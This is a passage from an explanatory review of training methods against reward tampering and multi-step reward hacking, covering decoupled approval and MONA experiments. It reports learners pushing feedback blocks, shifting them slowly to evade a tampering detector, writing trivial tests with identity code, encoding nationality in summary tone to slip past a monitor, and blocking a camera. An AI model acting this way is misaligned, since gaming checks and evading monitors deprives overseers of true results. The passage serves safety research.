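$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last term splits into a product because the executed action, which determines $b$, is independent of the query. The second factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. This leaves the update that honest ratings would have produced. The method has the same effect as a stop-gradient on the rating, but works for a learner that has no access to the rating's derivative.

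The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Suppose instead that a bump adds 10 points only to ratings of bumping. If the robot bumps with probability $p$, the average rating is $10p$ for bumping and 1 for delivering, so training favours bumping once $p$ exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method can still work while tampering is rare. The overseer must also rate the long-run merit of actions nobody carried out, which is harder than rating what happened.

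Experiments with the method used a simulated 3D world where the learner collects apples. Feedback reaches the learner through pairs of blocks. The distance between the blocks in each pair encodes a number, so the learner can change its feedback by pushing them. A network trained on the true reward provided the ratings in place of a human overseer, and its ratings were not designed to discourage tampering.

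| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
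| True reward, out of the learner's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row gives the disturbance rate expected from a learner that gains nothing by tampering, and decoupled policy gradients matched it. The detector had caught every tampering episode by an earlier agent, but it failed against the new agent, which learned to shift each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The figures are averages over only two training runs per method.

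Most of the improvement came before decoupling, because all the approval learners optimise only the next rating and so have no incentive to seek out blocks to push. Those without decoupling still tampered when they happened to come across the blocks on the way to the apples.

### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, rely on this short-sightedness alone. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Instead of the return, a MONA learner maximises

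$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The learner can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues use an influence diagram to prove that the learner has no incentive to control later states or rewards. For example, it would gain nothing from a higher speed cap next month. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, so the method addresses only cheating that needs several steps.

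The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, giving both learners the same rewards. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner answered a sorting problem with ten copies of one test, whose input was already sorted, and code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA learner wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs per method, the MONA learner earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

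In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises references to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The model earns 1 point for matching the rewarded decision and $-1$ for missing it, so the best average it can get without using nationality is $0.7-0.3=0.4$. The model trained with MONA reached about that level. The ordinarily trained model exceeded it by describing applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone, while monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers swapped the nationality on otherwise identical applications, the ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

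However, the monitor did not cause the model to hide its reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary learner still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

The third environment is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) extracts the final rates for neural-network policies from the released data. After ordinary training, the agent used the camera trick in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After training with MONA, it used the trick in 0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA also eliminated the trick when training started from a policy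 that always used it.

A fourth environment, with two agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents tried it and then gave it up, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

### What short-sightedness costs

A MONA learner misses good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. The standard example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second Go game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared their view wouldn't have approved it. If approval equals the true long-run value of each action, MONA finds the best policy. If it reflects how an expert would carry on, MONA does at least as well as that expert. The loss in performance therefore depends on how well the overseer can judge an action's long-run value. In early 2025,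 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of that time because they thought monitoring could still handle them.

Approval has to come from the overseer's prediction, made without seeing what the action led to, because basing approval on results restores the problem. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the outcome as approval. The learner again put nationality into the tone of its summaries, this time to steer the frozen copy.

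In the grid, noisier approval meant that the agent had to optimise over more steps to finish the task, but optimising over more steps also made the camera trick more likely. A short horizon is not guaranteed to exclude every long scheme, since the first step of one may happen to be rewarded immediately. MONA also gives no protection against cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the code can list the expected answers to the tests.

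Heath also tried replacing the perfect approval signal in the grid with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the chance of intended behaviour and of cheating, and the difference served as approval. The best run showed no cheating, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely finishes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence for safety. This version also needs examples labelled as cheating, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise cheating.
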